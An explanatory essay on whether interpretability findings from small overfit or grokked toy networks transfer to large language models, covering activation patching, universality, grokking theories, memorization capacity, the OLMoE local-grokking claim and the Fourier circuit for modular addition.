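# Do interpretability findings from overfit toy models transfer to models that generalize?

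## Small models, overfitting and what it means for a finding to transfer

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which an automatic training process adjusts until the program does well on a set of examples. Nobody writes down the steps a trained network follows to reach its answers, and in most cases nobody knows them. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work them out. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) sets a practical standard, under which researchers understand a network when they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal such as controlling it.

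Much of the most complete interpretability work is on toy models, which are small networks trained on a simple, usually artificial task so that researchers can study every part of them. Many of these networks spent some or all of their training memorizing a short list of examples. The language models people use are vastly larger, and their developers want them to handle text that was not in their training data. A finding from a toy model might not transfer to them because it depends on the network being a toy, or because it depends on the network having overfitted its data. These concerns are easy to confuse, but they are separate because a network can have either property without the other.

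### Features, circuits and interventions

Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers, its activations. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, gave the field the terms it uses to describe them. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in the activations. A direction is a weighted combination of those numbers, here one that rises when the property is present. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them to carry out a computation. Their main example was InceptionV1, an image classifier, in which they found neurons that respond to curves at particular angles. Neurons in later layers combine these to detect circles and other rounded shapes. To check their reading of the weights, they set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, and the result behaved much like the trained one.

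Most claims about circuits rest on causal interventions, in which researchers change a network's internal activations during a run and observe the effect on the output. The most common form is activation patching, which *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains with a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt but overwrites one component's output with the saved value. If this makes "Paris" more likely relative to "Rome", that component carries information about the landmark. Because both prompts are in English and ask about a place, the experiment cannot locate the parts of the model that deal with those shared features.

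Patching can run in two directions. Copying activations from a run that shows the behaviour into one that does not tests whether a component is sufficient to restore it, and copying the other way tests whether the component is necessary. A component can pass one test and fail the other. If an output requires components A and B together, restoring A alone does not bring the output back, although breaking A alone destroys it. If either component is enough, breaking A has no effect because B still works. Language models do contain backup components that take over when researchers disable the usual ones. Heimersheim and Nanda also stress that a patching result holds only for the kind of prompts in the experiment. A circuit is therefore a claim about a certain range of inputs, so the problem of transfer arises even within a single model.

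### Why researchers start small

Small models are easier to study. *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) compares them to the fruit flies of neuroscience, because researchers can train thousands of small models and map each one connection by connection. On an artificial task, researchers can also run the network on every possible input, and they know in advance what a correct solution looks like.

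Even with these advantages, a finding in a toy model can be wrong. One toy task is to combine two reorderings of five objects into the single reordering that has the same effect. There are 120 reorderings, so the task has 14,400 input pairs in total. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks with one hidden layer on this task and concluded that the networks convert each reordering into a matrix, multiply the two matrices and read the answer off the product. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the setup and found no matrix multiplication beyond a trivial one-dimensional case. They argue that the neurons sort reorderings into classes, such as all those that put a given object in a given position, and that the network finds the answer by ruling classes out.

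Most of the evidence for the matrix account fitted the class-sorting account equally well, so observation alone could not decide between them. One of the interventions by Stander and colleagues does distinguish them. Neurons in these networks turn negative values into zero. On the class-sorting account, a neuron only has to distinguish zero from everything else, so discarding negative values loses useful information. When Stander and colleagues swapped in a function that keeps the size of negative values, the networks' error went down, which the matrix account does not predict.

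In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure that both earlier teams had overlooked and proposed an explanation that draws on each team's work. They also tested the explanations more strictly, by trying to turn each one into a mathematical guarantee of the network's accuracy that takes less computation than trying every input. Their explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained, while they could get no useful guarantee from the earlier explanations. This is a clear improvement, but more than half of these very small networks still lack a guarantee that strong.

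### Memorizing and generalizing on one small task

Pearce and colleagues also use a task simple enough to show what overfitting looks like inside a network. The input is a string of thirty ones and zeros. The correct output is 1 if the first three digits contain an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. The other 27 digits are irrelevant. More than a billion such strings exist, and the network trained on a fixed set of 1,200.

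A network can get all 1,200 training strings right by using the rule, which needs only three digits. It can also do so by using the irrelevant digits, which differ from string to string, to tell the examples apart. Storing particular examples this way instead of learning the rule is memorization. It is a form of overfitting, which means fitting the training data in ways that do not carry over to new data. A network generalizes when it performs correctly on data outside the training set, which here means strings it has never processed.

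The network first memorized the training strings. Its accuracy on them rose while its accuracy on new strings stayed at chance, and its weights were large and spread across all 30 digits. Much later, its accuracy on new strings rose sharply, and by then the weights on the 27 irrelevant digits had shrunk almost to zero. Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking.

Weight decay, a penalty during training that pushes weights towards zero, drove the change. Memorizing these strings takes many large weights and applying the rule takes few, so the penalty favours the rule. Pearce and colleagues trained over a thousand networks on this task to see how far the outcome depends on such settings. With too little weight decay, a network stayed overfitted. With more, it memorized first and generalized later. With more still, it learned the rule without memorizing first, and with too much it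 learned nothing. Grokking therefore occurs only within a range of settings, and researchers who study it have usually chosen those settings to produce it.

Double descent is the pattern in which error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as the amount of data, the size of the model or the length of training grows. On the digit task, for example, a network trained on 2,000 strings could do worse on new strings than one trained on 500, while one trained on 10,000 did better than both. *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) reports such a rise in error in a different toy model, at dataset sizes between those where the network stored individual examples and those where it represented general features.

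### Which training regime a finding comes from

The phrase "overfit toy model" covers several situations that have little in common. The table compares four of them with ordinary language-model pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

| Training regime | Training data | Typical result | Toy? | Overfit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited fresh data | New artificial examples at every step | General features, as many as the network has room for | Yes | No |
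| Small fixed dataset, memorized | The same few examples, over and over | Stored examples | Yes | Yes |
| Small fixed dataset, memorized and then generalized (grokking) | The same examples, over and over, usually with weight decay | Stored examples at first, a general rule later | Yes | Only until the rule takes over |
| Narrow fine-tuning of a large pretrained model | A modest set of texts about one behaviour or subject | A strong new habit on top of existing abilities | No | Often, with respect to the new texts |
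| Ordinary pretraining | A huge body of text, most of it about once | Broad ability, plus some memorized passages | No | Mostly not |

Some of the best-known toy results come from models that were not overfit when they were studied. The original models of superposition (the packing of more features into a network than it has dimensions) trained on unlimited data, and Henighan and colleagues describe that earlier work, much of it their own, as confined to an "underfitting regime". Superposition in these models therefore cannot be a by-product of overfitting, though it may still owe something to the artificial data. The reordering networks did overfit for a time, but Stander and colleagues analysed them only after they had reached perfect accuracy on held-out examples, so the disputed algorithm comes from networks that were no longer overfit.

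These grokked networks were still trained differently from a language model. They saw the same examples thousands of times and went through a stage of near-total memorization. A language model that sees most of its training text about once has little opportunity for such a stage, except on passages that recur. Narrowly fine-tuned models are full-sized networks, but the last stretch of their training was as repetitive and one-sided as a toy model's. Safety researchers use them as model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to show an unwanted behaviour.

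### Four things that can transfer

A finding transfers if it also holds in another model, and it can transfer in part. The phenomenon may recur, as when a large model also generalizes late. The representation may recur, with the other model encoding the same property in the same form. The algorithm may recur, with the other model using that representation in the same sequence of steps. Or only the research method may transfer, in which case a technique that worked on the toy model also works on the large one, even if the results differ.

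An invented example shows how a representation can transfer without the algorithm that uses it. Suppose researchers train a toy network only to say which of two cities is further north. They find a direction in its activations that tracks latitude, and a circuit that subtracts one city's latitude from the other's. They also find a latitude direction in a large language model, with Oslo, Rome and Cairo in the right order along it. At this point, the evidence for transfer looks strong. They then ask both models to compare Oslo with Rome, but overwrite Oslo's latitude with Cairo's. The toy network switches its answer to Rome. The language model still answers Oslo, because it retrieves the two countries and compares Norway with Italy, and uses the latitude direction for something else.

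Researchers have much more evidence about shared representations than about shared algorithms, partly because similarity between activations is easy to measure. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) collects results in which networks with different random starting weights, widths and architectures, and even networks for images and text, develop similar representations. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) finds that in language models this similarity depends on the layer. On a standard similarity score, where 1 means the same geometry and 0 means no relation, different models scored 0.875 in the layers before the answer is fixed and 0.274 in the layers after, with most of the drop in a narrow band of layers. The paper also reports features that the models share but that, like the latitude direction, have no causal effect on their answers.

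The paper infers that findings about how models process input should carry over from one model to another. Its examples include induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current word or word fragment and copy what followed it. It expects findings about late-stage reasoning mostly not to carry over. Judging by similarity scores alone, this second prediction seems to me better supported. Models with different late representations can hardly share the circuits built on them, but high similarity in the early layers is weaker evidence for shared circuits because the two city models would also score high.

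Deciding whether two models share an algorithm also requires a standard of sameness. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, observes that the field has not agreed on one and proposes five respects in which components of two models can correspond: what they do, when they appear in training, where they sit in the network, how they connect to other components, and what region of weight space they occupy. Trott tested two of these, when and where, on attention heads, the components of a language model that move information between positions in a text. The test looked for heads that attend to the immediately preceding token (a word or word fragment) in four sizes of the Pythia language models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine training runs of each. Such heads emerged at around 1,000 training steps at every size,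 but the layer in which they formed varied considerably. Trott measured only where the heads direct their attention, so the result does not show whether they do the same job in each model.

### The universality hypothesis

Most hopes for transfer rest on the universality hypothesis, that different models form similar features and circuits when they train on similar tasks. Olah and colleagues proposed it as a speculation. They had seen curve detectors in four families of image model but called their evidence anecdotal. They wrote that if the strongest form of the hypothesis held, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and consult it for each new model. If it were mostly false, researchers would have to focus on a few socially important models and hope that these stopped changing every year.

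Chughtai and colleagues argue that the value of studying toy models depends on whether universality holds. If it does, the insights and principles that researchers find in small models will transfer to the state-of-the-art models in practical use. If it doesn't, small models may still teach some general principles, but they argue that the field should shift its effort to scalable, more automated techniques that work directly on the models we want to understand. Without universality, much of the detail found in toy models would describe only those models.

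Chughtai and colleagues distinguished strong universality, in which the same features and circuits arise in all models with similar training, from weak universality, in which models share underlying principles but implement them in somewhat arbitrary ways. They found the same general algorithm across seven families of combination task and two architectures. But when they trained 50 networks on the five-object task, changing only the random starting point, the networks differed in which mathematical components they used and how many. They took this as support for weak universality and evidence against strong universality. The later dispute over the algorithm weakens the case for the weak form more than the case against the strong one, because the variation between runs does not depend on whose account of the algorithm is right.

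The degree of universality also depends on how finely researchers describe a circuit. Earlier work had reported two distinct circuits for modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock), which seemed to contradict the universality hypothesis. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) studied whole groups of neurons together, where others had studied neurons individually, and concluded that both circuits implement the same algorithm.

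No result on small networks can close one gap in the conditional argument. The hypothesis concerns models trained on similar tasks, and combining reorderings is not much like predicting internet text. Extending the finding to a large model requires the further premise that the large model's task includes the toy task, under pressures that favour the same solution. Chughtai and colleagues left testing larger models on practical tasks to future work.

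Studying large models directly is also difficult. According to *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026), direct circuit discovery at scale is still fairly rare, and most of it concerns models of around 8 billion parameters or fewer. It is also worth the effort only if the circuits are somewhat universal, meaning that they recur across models. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) asks whether two teams that used the same architecture and data would end up with the same attention heads, and warns that a circuit found in a single trained model may not survive retraining. A developer who maps a circuit in this year's model and then trains a successor therefore has to ask whether the finding transfers, just as someone who starts from a toy model does, although the developer's two models are more alike.

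## The shift from memorizing to generalizing, in small models and in pretraining

A training pattern such as grokking can carry over from one model to another even if no circuit does. Since 2025, several papers have reported something like grokking in language models. Whether it is the same phenomenon depends on what conditions delay generalization in small networks and whether pretraining meets the same conditions.

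### The first grokking experiment

*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to fill in tables of arithmetic operations. The network had about 400,000 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In the best-known run, the operation was division modulo 97, where 1 divided by 2 is 49 because 2 times 49 is 98, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. The network received each number as an unrelated symbol, so it started with no information about the numbers' order or size. It trained on half of the table and was tested on the other half.

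The network's accuracy on the training half was close to perfect within 1,000 training steps. It showed very little sign of generalizing to the other half until about step 100,000, and it needed close to a million steps to reach similar accuracy there.

The delay before generalization depended heavily on the amount of training data. When the task was to compose permutations of five objects and the training set held about 25 to 30% of the table, cutting the training data by 1% raised the median time to generalize by 40 to 50%. With much larger training sets, accuracy on the training and held-out entries rose more or less together. Long delays were therefore typical only when the training set was close to the smallest that allowed generalization. On one of the more complicated operations, the network never generalized within the step limit, even when trained on 95% of the table.

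Power and colleagues also compared training settings and found that weight decay helped most. With it, the network needed less than half as much data as with most of the alternatives. But they left weight decay out of their best-known run to emphasize how late generalization can begin, and this choice later became a problem for the leading explanation.

### Two circuits in competition

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute grokking to competition between circuits that memorize and circuits that apply a general rule. Both kinds can answer every training question correctly, so training accuracy doesn't explain why a network would shift from one to the other. They differ in efficiency, which the paper defines as the size of the logits a circuit produces for a given parameter norm. A logit is the score a network assigns to a possible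 answer before converting the scores into probabilities. The parameter norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

With weight decay, training minimizes the sum of two terms:

total loss = prediction loss + (λ/2) × (parameter norm)²

where λ sets the strength of the weight decay. A network that already answers every training question correctly can still reduce its prediction loss by enlarging its logits, which makes it more confident. Larger weights achieve this, but they also raise the second term. Suppose that the memorizing circuit needs a norm of 2 to produce the logits that the general circuit produces with a norm of 1. The memorizing circuit then pays four times the penalty for the same confidence. Training can lower the total loss by strengthening the general circuit and weakening the other, long after training accuracy has stopped changing.

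This explains why the network ends up with the rule, but generalization is delayed only if the general circuit also forms more slowly than the memorizing one. Varma and colleagues checked this in a simulation where both circuits were fixed lookup tables and training adjusted only how much each contributed. The simulation reproduced the grokking curve. But when both circuits learned at the same speed, test loss fell together with training loss, and when the general circuit was less efficient than the memorizing one, test loss never fell.

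Varma and colleagues tested how dataset size affects memorizing and general circuits, using one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 113, which has 12,769 possible input pairs. A general circuit already gets a new training example right, so it needs no extra weight when the example is added. A memorizing circuit needs more weight to store the example. Memorization should therefore become less efficient as the dataset grows, and at some critical dataset size the two circuits should be equally efficient. As the dataset grew, networks trained on random answers, which they could only memorize, needed larger norms to produce the same logits, as predicted. Networks that relied almost entirely on the general circuit needed the same norm at every size.

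If efficiency decides the outcome, the shift to generalizing should also be reversible. Varma and colleagues took networks that had reached perfect accuracy on the full set of sums and kept training them on only a small subset. When the subset was small enough, accuracy on the other sums collapsed to nearly zero, while the networks still answered the sums in the subset correctly. They call this ungrokking. They had also predicted that the strength of weight decay would not affect the subset size at which the collapse occurs, because that size depends only on the circuits' relative efficiency, and the results agreed. Their theory allowed for a late rise to middling accuracy near that size, and at least 6 of 200 runs ended that way.

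Ungrokking is good evidence for the theory, because Varma and colleagues predicted it before anyone had reported it. But the critical dataset size is less well defined than the theory suggests. Networks that started from the general solution ended at around 70% accuracy with 800 to 1,000 training examples, while one that started from random weights ended at a similar accuracy with about 2,000. The outcome therefore depends on which circuits the network happens to learn, as well as on how efficient the best ones are.

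The theory also relies on weight decay, which the best-known run of Power and colleagues didn't use. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent has a similar effect even without weight decay, and that weight decay adds to it. This would explain why grokking takes longer with less weight decay, but it remains a conjecture. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) supports part of the theory with a proof that, in regularized training, a delay can occur only if the memorizing solution has a larger norm than the one that replaces it. Training without explicit weight decay is still harder to explain. Pearce and colleagues found a small network, trained on modular addition without weight decay, that began to generalize and then switched to memorizing.

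Grokking does not require arithmetic data. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced it on tasks with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic tasks. According to Varma and colleagues, *Omnigrok* induced grokking by starting the networks with very large weights. Such a network memorizes quickly, and weight decay then takes a long time to shrink the weights to the range where it generalizes. Because researchers can induce grokking on language data by choosing unusually large initial weights, observing it there is weak evidence about ordinary pretraining.

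Varma and colleagues expect the general ideas of circuits, efficiency and learning speed to apply in realistic settings, but the sharp transition also requires two distinct clusters of circuits, one fast, inefficient and memorizing and the other slow, efficient and general, with nothing in between. Language modelling requires spelling, grammar, arithmetic and many other skills, and the circuits for these probably vary widely in learning speed and efficiency. Efficiency is also harder to define when no circuit answers all the training questions correctly. The same competition between circuits could therefore take place throughout pretraining without a visible jump.

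### A race between two learning times

Model size matters as well as dataset size. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, found that larger networks need fewer examples to grok addition modulo 113, about 3,000 for a network 64 numbers wide and about 4,000 for one 32 numbers wide. A network too small to memorize its whole training set memorized some of the examples first, then began to generalize while its training accuracy was still rising.

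They also mixed the addition task with a second one that could only be memorized. Accuracy on new sums then stayed near zero until the model was about 1,570 times larger than addition alone required. A language model also has to store many facts while it learns general rules. If memorizing and generalizing compete for the same parameters, the timing of generalization in a single-task network is a poor guide to its timing in pretraining.

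Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, tried to predict the model size at which grokking begins. They used small transformers and division modulo a prime number p. The full table has p(p − 1) entries, since division by zero has no answer. If a fraction α of the table is training data, then storing all the training answers as if they were random takes

K = αp(p − 1) · log₂(p + 2)

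bits. Song and Ye call K the dataset complexity. The formula has p + 2 instead of p because the network's vocabulary also includes a division sign and an equals sign. To find out how much their networks could store, they trained some of them on random answers and measured a capacity of about 0.785 bits per parameter.

With p = 113 and α = 1/2, the training set has 6,328 examples at about 6.85 bits each, or about 43,300 bits in total. At 0.785 bits per parameter, a network needs about 55,000 parameters to memorize it. In Song and Ye's design, a network of that size has a width of about 38.

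Grokking began only above the size predicted to be necessary for memorization. Some networks slightly below that size already reached near-perfect accuracy on both training and test data, so they must have found a solution more compact than a list of answers. Networks somewhat above it had room to memorize but still generalized with no delay. By a width of 62, or about 138,000 parameters, all ten runs generalized late.

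Song and Ye explain the gap by comparing how long a network takes to memorize with how long it takes to generalize. The memorization time is the number of epochs, or passes through the training data, that the network needs to fit an equally large set of random answers. The generalization time is the number of epochs it needs to reach 99% accuracy on divisions outside the training set. If the generalization time is shorter, the network never goes through a stage of pure memorization.

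Larger networks memorize and generalize faster, but memorization speeds up more. In one of Song and Ye's fits, memorization takes about 12 × e^(11.1f) epochs, where f is the share of the network's capacity that the dataset would fill. For p = 113, a network with 138,000 parameters has f = 0.4, which gives about 1,030 epochs. Doubling its size halves f and cuts the memorization time to about 110 epochs, but reduces the generalization time by only a little more than half. As networks grow, memorization therefore becomes faster than generalization, and a delay appears between the two.

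Across ten primes between 97 and 139, the size at which the memorization and generalization times were equal had almost the same rank order as the size at which grokking began (rank correlation 0.988). However, grokking began at sizes about 32% smaller. Some error is expected because the memorization time comes from a separate run on random data, and the generalization time includes any memorizing the network does along the way. The error also changed with the training settings, so the method needs recalibrating for each new setup.

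K grows roughly with the square of p, which slows memorization at larger primes. When Song and Ye extended their fitted curves, the two times stopped crossing at p of about 168, so no network of any size should grok consistently above that. The boundary was approximate, and they found five exceptions at primes of 173, 181 and 191. But at 197 and 199, no model size they sampled generalized late in all ten runs.

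At p = 199, 30 of 190 runs still generalized late, including seven of the ten at one width. Song and Ye count generalization as late if a network reaches 98% accuracy on the test data at least one epoch after it reaches 99% on the training data. In the 62-wide networks for p = 113, the shortest delay was two epochs, far from the thousandfold gap that Power and colleagues reported. The boundary therefore marks where even short delays stop occurring reliably, and it depends on how many runs the researchers require to show a delay.

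Still, the trend matches the earlier results. Power and colleagues found that the delay before generalization shrank as the training set grew. Huang and colleagues saw grokking in networks as narrow as 32, but they trained on at most a third of the table, while Song and Ye used half. Grokking occurs when the training set is small enough that the network memorizes it first but large enough that the network eventually generalizes.

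The networks that generalized at once also show that the delay is not needed to reach a general solution. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) similarly reports that grokked and non-grokked transformers follow the same reasoning paths. A circuit found in a grokked network could therefore also exist in a language model that never grokked.

### How much of its training data a language model can store

Measuring memorization is harder for text than for division tables, because a model can predict a sentence it has read without having stored it. For example, it may complete a sum correctly by adding the numbers. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) therefore compare the model with a reference model that represents general knowledge of the data. They define unintended memorization as the number of bits the trained model saves in encoding a particular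 text, beyond those the reference model already saves.

GPT-style models trained on random sequences stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. Random sequences have no patterns to generalize from, so everything the models stored about them was memorized. Once the models reached that limit, training on more data did not increase the total. Doubling the numerical precision of the weights raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision was not used to store data.

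With web text, unintended memorization rose with dataset size until the model's capacity was full, and then fell. Loss on new text showed double descent around the same point. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model which can no longer store examples individually has to share information between them, and that this leads to generalization. With large enough datasets, their models completed training passages word for word no more often than unseen passages, so those completions were not evidence of memorization.

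Morris and colleagues describe this turning point as the start of "grokking", but it differs from the original phenomenon. Each point on their curve is a separate model trained on a different amount of data, so the curve does not show one model generalizing late in its training. They also attribute the shift to the model running out of room to store examples, whereas in Varma and colleagues' explanation of grokking, the network has room to store every example but moves to the rule because the rule needs smaller weights. The closest toy equivalent is Huang and colleagues' network that was too small to memorize its training set.

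Ordinary pretraining is far past this point. Morris and colleagues mention an 8-billion-parameter model trained on around 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, such a model can store about 3.6 gigabytes, roughly one two-thousandth of the size of its training text. Compressing the text would not come close to closing that gap. A large language model can therefore memorize at most part of its training set, whereas the division network memorized all of its training set before it generalized.

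Measured capacity depends on the method, so the two figures of 3.6 and 0.785 bits per parameter don't establish that one kind of network stores more than four times as much as the other. A third measurement, in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (Nguyen, Norman and Reddy, 2026), shows how much the method can change the figure.

| Source | Random training data | What counts as stored | Bits per parameter |
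|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048 | Bits saved on every token | About 3.6 |
| Song and Ye | Four symbols and an answer, each from a vocabulary of 115 | Bits saved on the answer only | About 0.785 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Sequences of 100 ones and zeros, some far more frequent than others | Whole sequences predicted with at least 90% accuracy | About 0.5 to 1 |

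The training differed too. Song and Ye used strong weight decay and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Both make it harder to store individual examples. They also stopped a run when its loss had not improved for 100 epochs, while Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps. All these figures are what a particular procedure achieved, and a better procedure might store more. At 3.6 bits per parameter, memorizing the table in the p = 113 example would take about 12,000 parameters instead of 55,000, but nobody has shown that Song and Ye's networks could store 3.6 bits per parameter under their training settings.

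### The claim that OLMoE grokked during pretraining

A language model could still memorize one part of its data, generalize from it later, and do the same with other parts at other times. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) report this pattern, which they call local grokking, in OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Li and colleagues analysed ten evenly spaced checkpoints, which are copies of the model that its developers saved during pretraining and published.

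They took 10,000 pretraining texts from each of four domains: mathematics, code, common sense and a specialist scientific subject. They counted a text as memorized from the first checkpoint at which the model's loss on it was below a threshold and stayed there, within 0.05 of its final value. For benchmark questions from the same domain, they recorded when the model began to answer each one correctly and kept doing so. The raw checkpoints follow instructions poorly, so the researchers briefly fine-tuned each one before testing it.

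Next they grouped the training texts by the checkpoint at which their loss settled, and the test questions by the checkpoint at which the answers settled. They measured how similar the groups were in meaning and used a matching algorithm to pair each training group with one test group. In the pairs they show, accuracy on the test questions rose well after the loss on the matching texts had levelled off. This delay was longer for training groups whose loss settled later.

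Li and colleagues also looked for internal changes during the delay. They recorded which experts each text passed through at each layer and counted the edits needed to turn one text's path into another's. After the loss had settled, paths within a domain became more alike, and each text's path became smoother from one layer to the next. Across checkpoints, the difference between paths correlated with test accuracy at between −0.93 and −0.98. Training loss was a much less reliable predictor of test accuracy.

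### Whether a low, stable loss is memorization

In the toy models, a gap between accuracy on training examples and on new ones identifies memorization. Li and colleagues use only the training loss, which can be low on a text because the model memorized that text or because it learned the language more generally.

Their thresholds make the second explanation likely for many texts. In a robustness check on the specialist domain, the loss threshold ranged from 1.5 to 2.0. In the usual units, those losses mean that the model gives the correct next token a typical probability of about 22% and 14%, respectively. A model that had stored a passage would give nearly every token a probability close to 1. Li and colleagues also set the threshold separately for each domain, so that 20 to 25% of the texts would count as memorized before the end of training. So by "memorized" they mean something like "among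 the texts the model soon learned to predict fairly well".

Another difficulty is that OLMoE read most of its training text about once, so its loss on a text can settle before it has read that text. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and write that earlier work might have counted such cases as generalization. They are generalization by the definitions used for toy models, because the model is doing well on data it has not yet trained on.

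Single-pass training does not rule out memorization. Nguyen and colleagues found that their largest one-layer models, after training on other random sequences, could memorize some new ones after one exposure. OLMoE may also have memorized some of its training texts. One could test this by comparing, at the same checkpoint, its loss on texts it had already been trained on with its loss on similar texts it had not.

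The way Li and colleagues selected their samples could also produce part of the pattern. They mainly studied questions that the model came to answer correctly and consistently before pretraining ended, and grouped them by when this happened. Each group's accuracy therefore has to rise at that time, whatever the cause. Likewise, a training group's loss has to be flat after the time used to define the group.

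The delay is the gap between these two times, and Li and colleagues concentrated on training texts that settled early because these leave more checkpoints to study. If a training group settled at the second of ten checkpoints, and test groups were equally likely to settle at any checkpoint regardless of the training texts, eight in ten test groups would still settle later and appear to show delayed generalization. The longer delays for later groups are harder to explain this way, since a late start leaves less time for a delay, but Li and colleagues illustrate them with only four pairs, all from mathematics.

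The routing results are more robust, because the paths became more alike under every threshold that Li and colleagues tried for deciding which experts to count. Pairs of one mathematics text and one code text showed no such trend, so the change is not a general drift in how the model uses its experts. The change suggests that OLMoE keeps reorganizing how it processes related texts after its loss on them has settled.

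The correlations with accuracy are weaker evidence than they look, because they come from at most ten checkpoints, all after accuracy had begun its sustained rise. Any two quantities that change steadily over the same period will correlate strongly. Paths were also very similar at the start of pretraining, before the model had learned much, so similar paths alone do not indicate generalization. Li and colleagues did not change the routing to see whether accuracy followed. Their mathematical result also assumes that the router stays fixed while the experts learn, whereas in OLMoE the router changes too.

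### Later tests with smaller language models

Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, object to two parts of this design. Fine-tuning each checkpoint before the test makes it unclear whether the delay comes from pretraining, and a definition based on training loss lacks the held-out examples used in the original experiments. Their own test avoids both problems.

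They trained language models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters on web text for 2,000 steps, then tested them on pairs of sentences, only one of which is grammatical. A model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. For each pair, they identified the shortest phrase that contains the grammatical contrast, such as "the cats sleep" against "the cats sleeps". A pair counted as exposed if either version of the phrase occurred word for word in the training text, and as held-out otherwise.

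On five of six suitable grammatical patterns, the models reached 80% accuracy on exposed pairs before unexposed ones. Muckatira and colleagues then randomly divided the pairs a thousand times, keeping the group sizes the same. For these five patterns, the real delay was longer than chance would explain in at least two of three training runs. The sixth pattern showed no delay, and they left it out of their main analysis. The same kind of control would be useful for Li and colleagues' paired groups.

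This is better evidence that generalization can lag behind exposure in pretraining, but the lag need not come from memorization. Phrases that occur word for word in web text probably contain more common words, which a model learns earlier in training, and random division does not remove that difference. A pair also counts as exposed if its phrase appears at any point in the 2,000 steps, even if the model has already started to get the pair right by then. Muckatira and colleagues call their result only an analogue of grokking, and note that a pair in the unexposed group may still test a rule that appeared in other phrases in the model's training data.

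Their internal measurements do not suggest the same process as those of Li and colleagues either. After the transition, the models' representations of a grammatical contrast were spread over more dimensions, whereas Li and colleagues found that the paths through OLMoE became simpler. The measures differ enough that both findings can be true, but they do not yet provide a common internal sign of delayed generalization.

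Training conditions become more like those of the original experiments when developers run out of new text and reuse what they have. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) reports that when a language model trains repeatedly on the same data, its performance can peak, decline and then rise again. The paper compares this second rise to grokking and suggests that the model may be finding general patterns after a period of overfitting. It does not establish whether grokking requires such a period. Measuring the model's loss on repeated and held-out text during the decline and second rise would help answer that.

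## Addition with periodic number representations, in small transformers and in language models

Researchers understand the circuit for modular addition in more detail than almost any other neural network circuit. Language models also have to add, so researchers can directly compare the toy circuit with what much larger models do.

### How a grokked network adds

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. It saw 30% of the possible pairs, trained with weight decay, and grokked after around 10,000 epochs. They then worked out how the trained model computes its answers.

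The network represents each number by its position on several circles. On each circle, the number n sits at an angle of

n × k × 360° / 113

where k is a whole number that differs from circle to circle. The positions repeat every 113/k numbers, which is the circle's period, just as a clock face has a period of 12 hours. In the main experiment the network used five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. It stores each position as two coordinates, the cosine and the sine of the angle. Such a representation is a Fourier feature, named after the mathematical method for splitting a pattern into waves of different periods.

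Take 50 + 80. The ordinary sum is 130, so the answer modulo 113 is 17. On the circle with k = 14, 50 sits at 70.1° and 80 at 328.1°. These angles add up to 398.2°, which is the same position as 38.2°, and 17 sits at 38.2°. Adding numbers modulo 113 is therefore equivalent to adding angles. The network has only the coordinates of each angle, so it needs the trigonometric formula

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

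and a similar one for the sine. In the example, this gives 0.34 × 0.85 − 0.94 × (−0.53), or about 0.79, which is the cosine of 38.2°.

One circle is not enough to identify the right answer. With k = 14 the period is about 8.07, so numbers that are 8 apart almost coincide. The wrong answer 25 is at 35.0°, only 3.2° from the right one. The network therefore scores every candidate answer on all five circles and adds up the scores. The score on each circle is the cosine of the angle between the sum and the candidate, which is 1 if they coincide and −1 if they are on opposite sides.

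| Candidate answer to 50 + 80 | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

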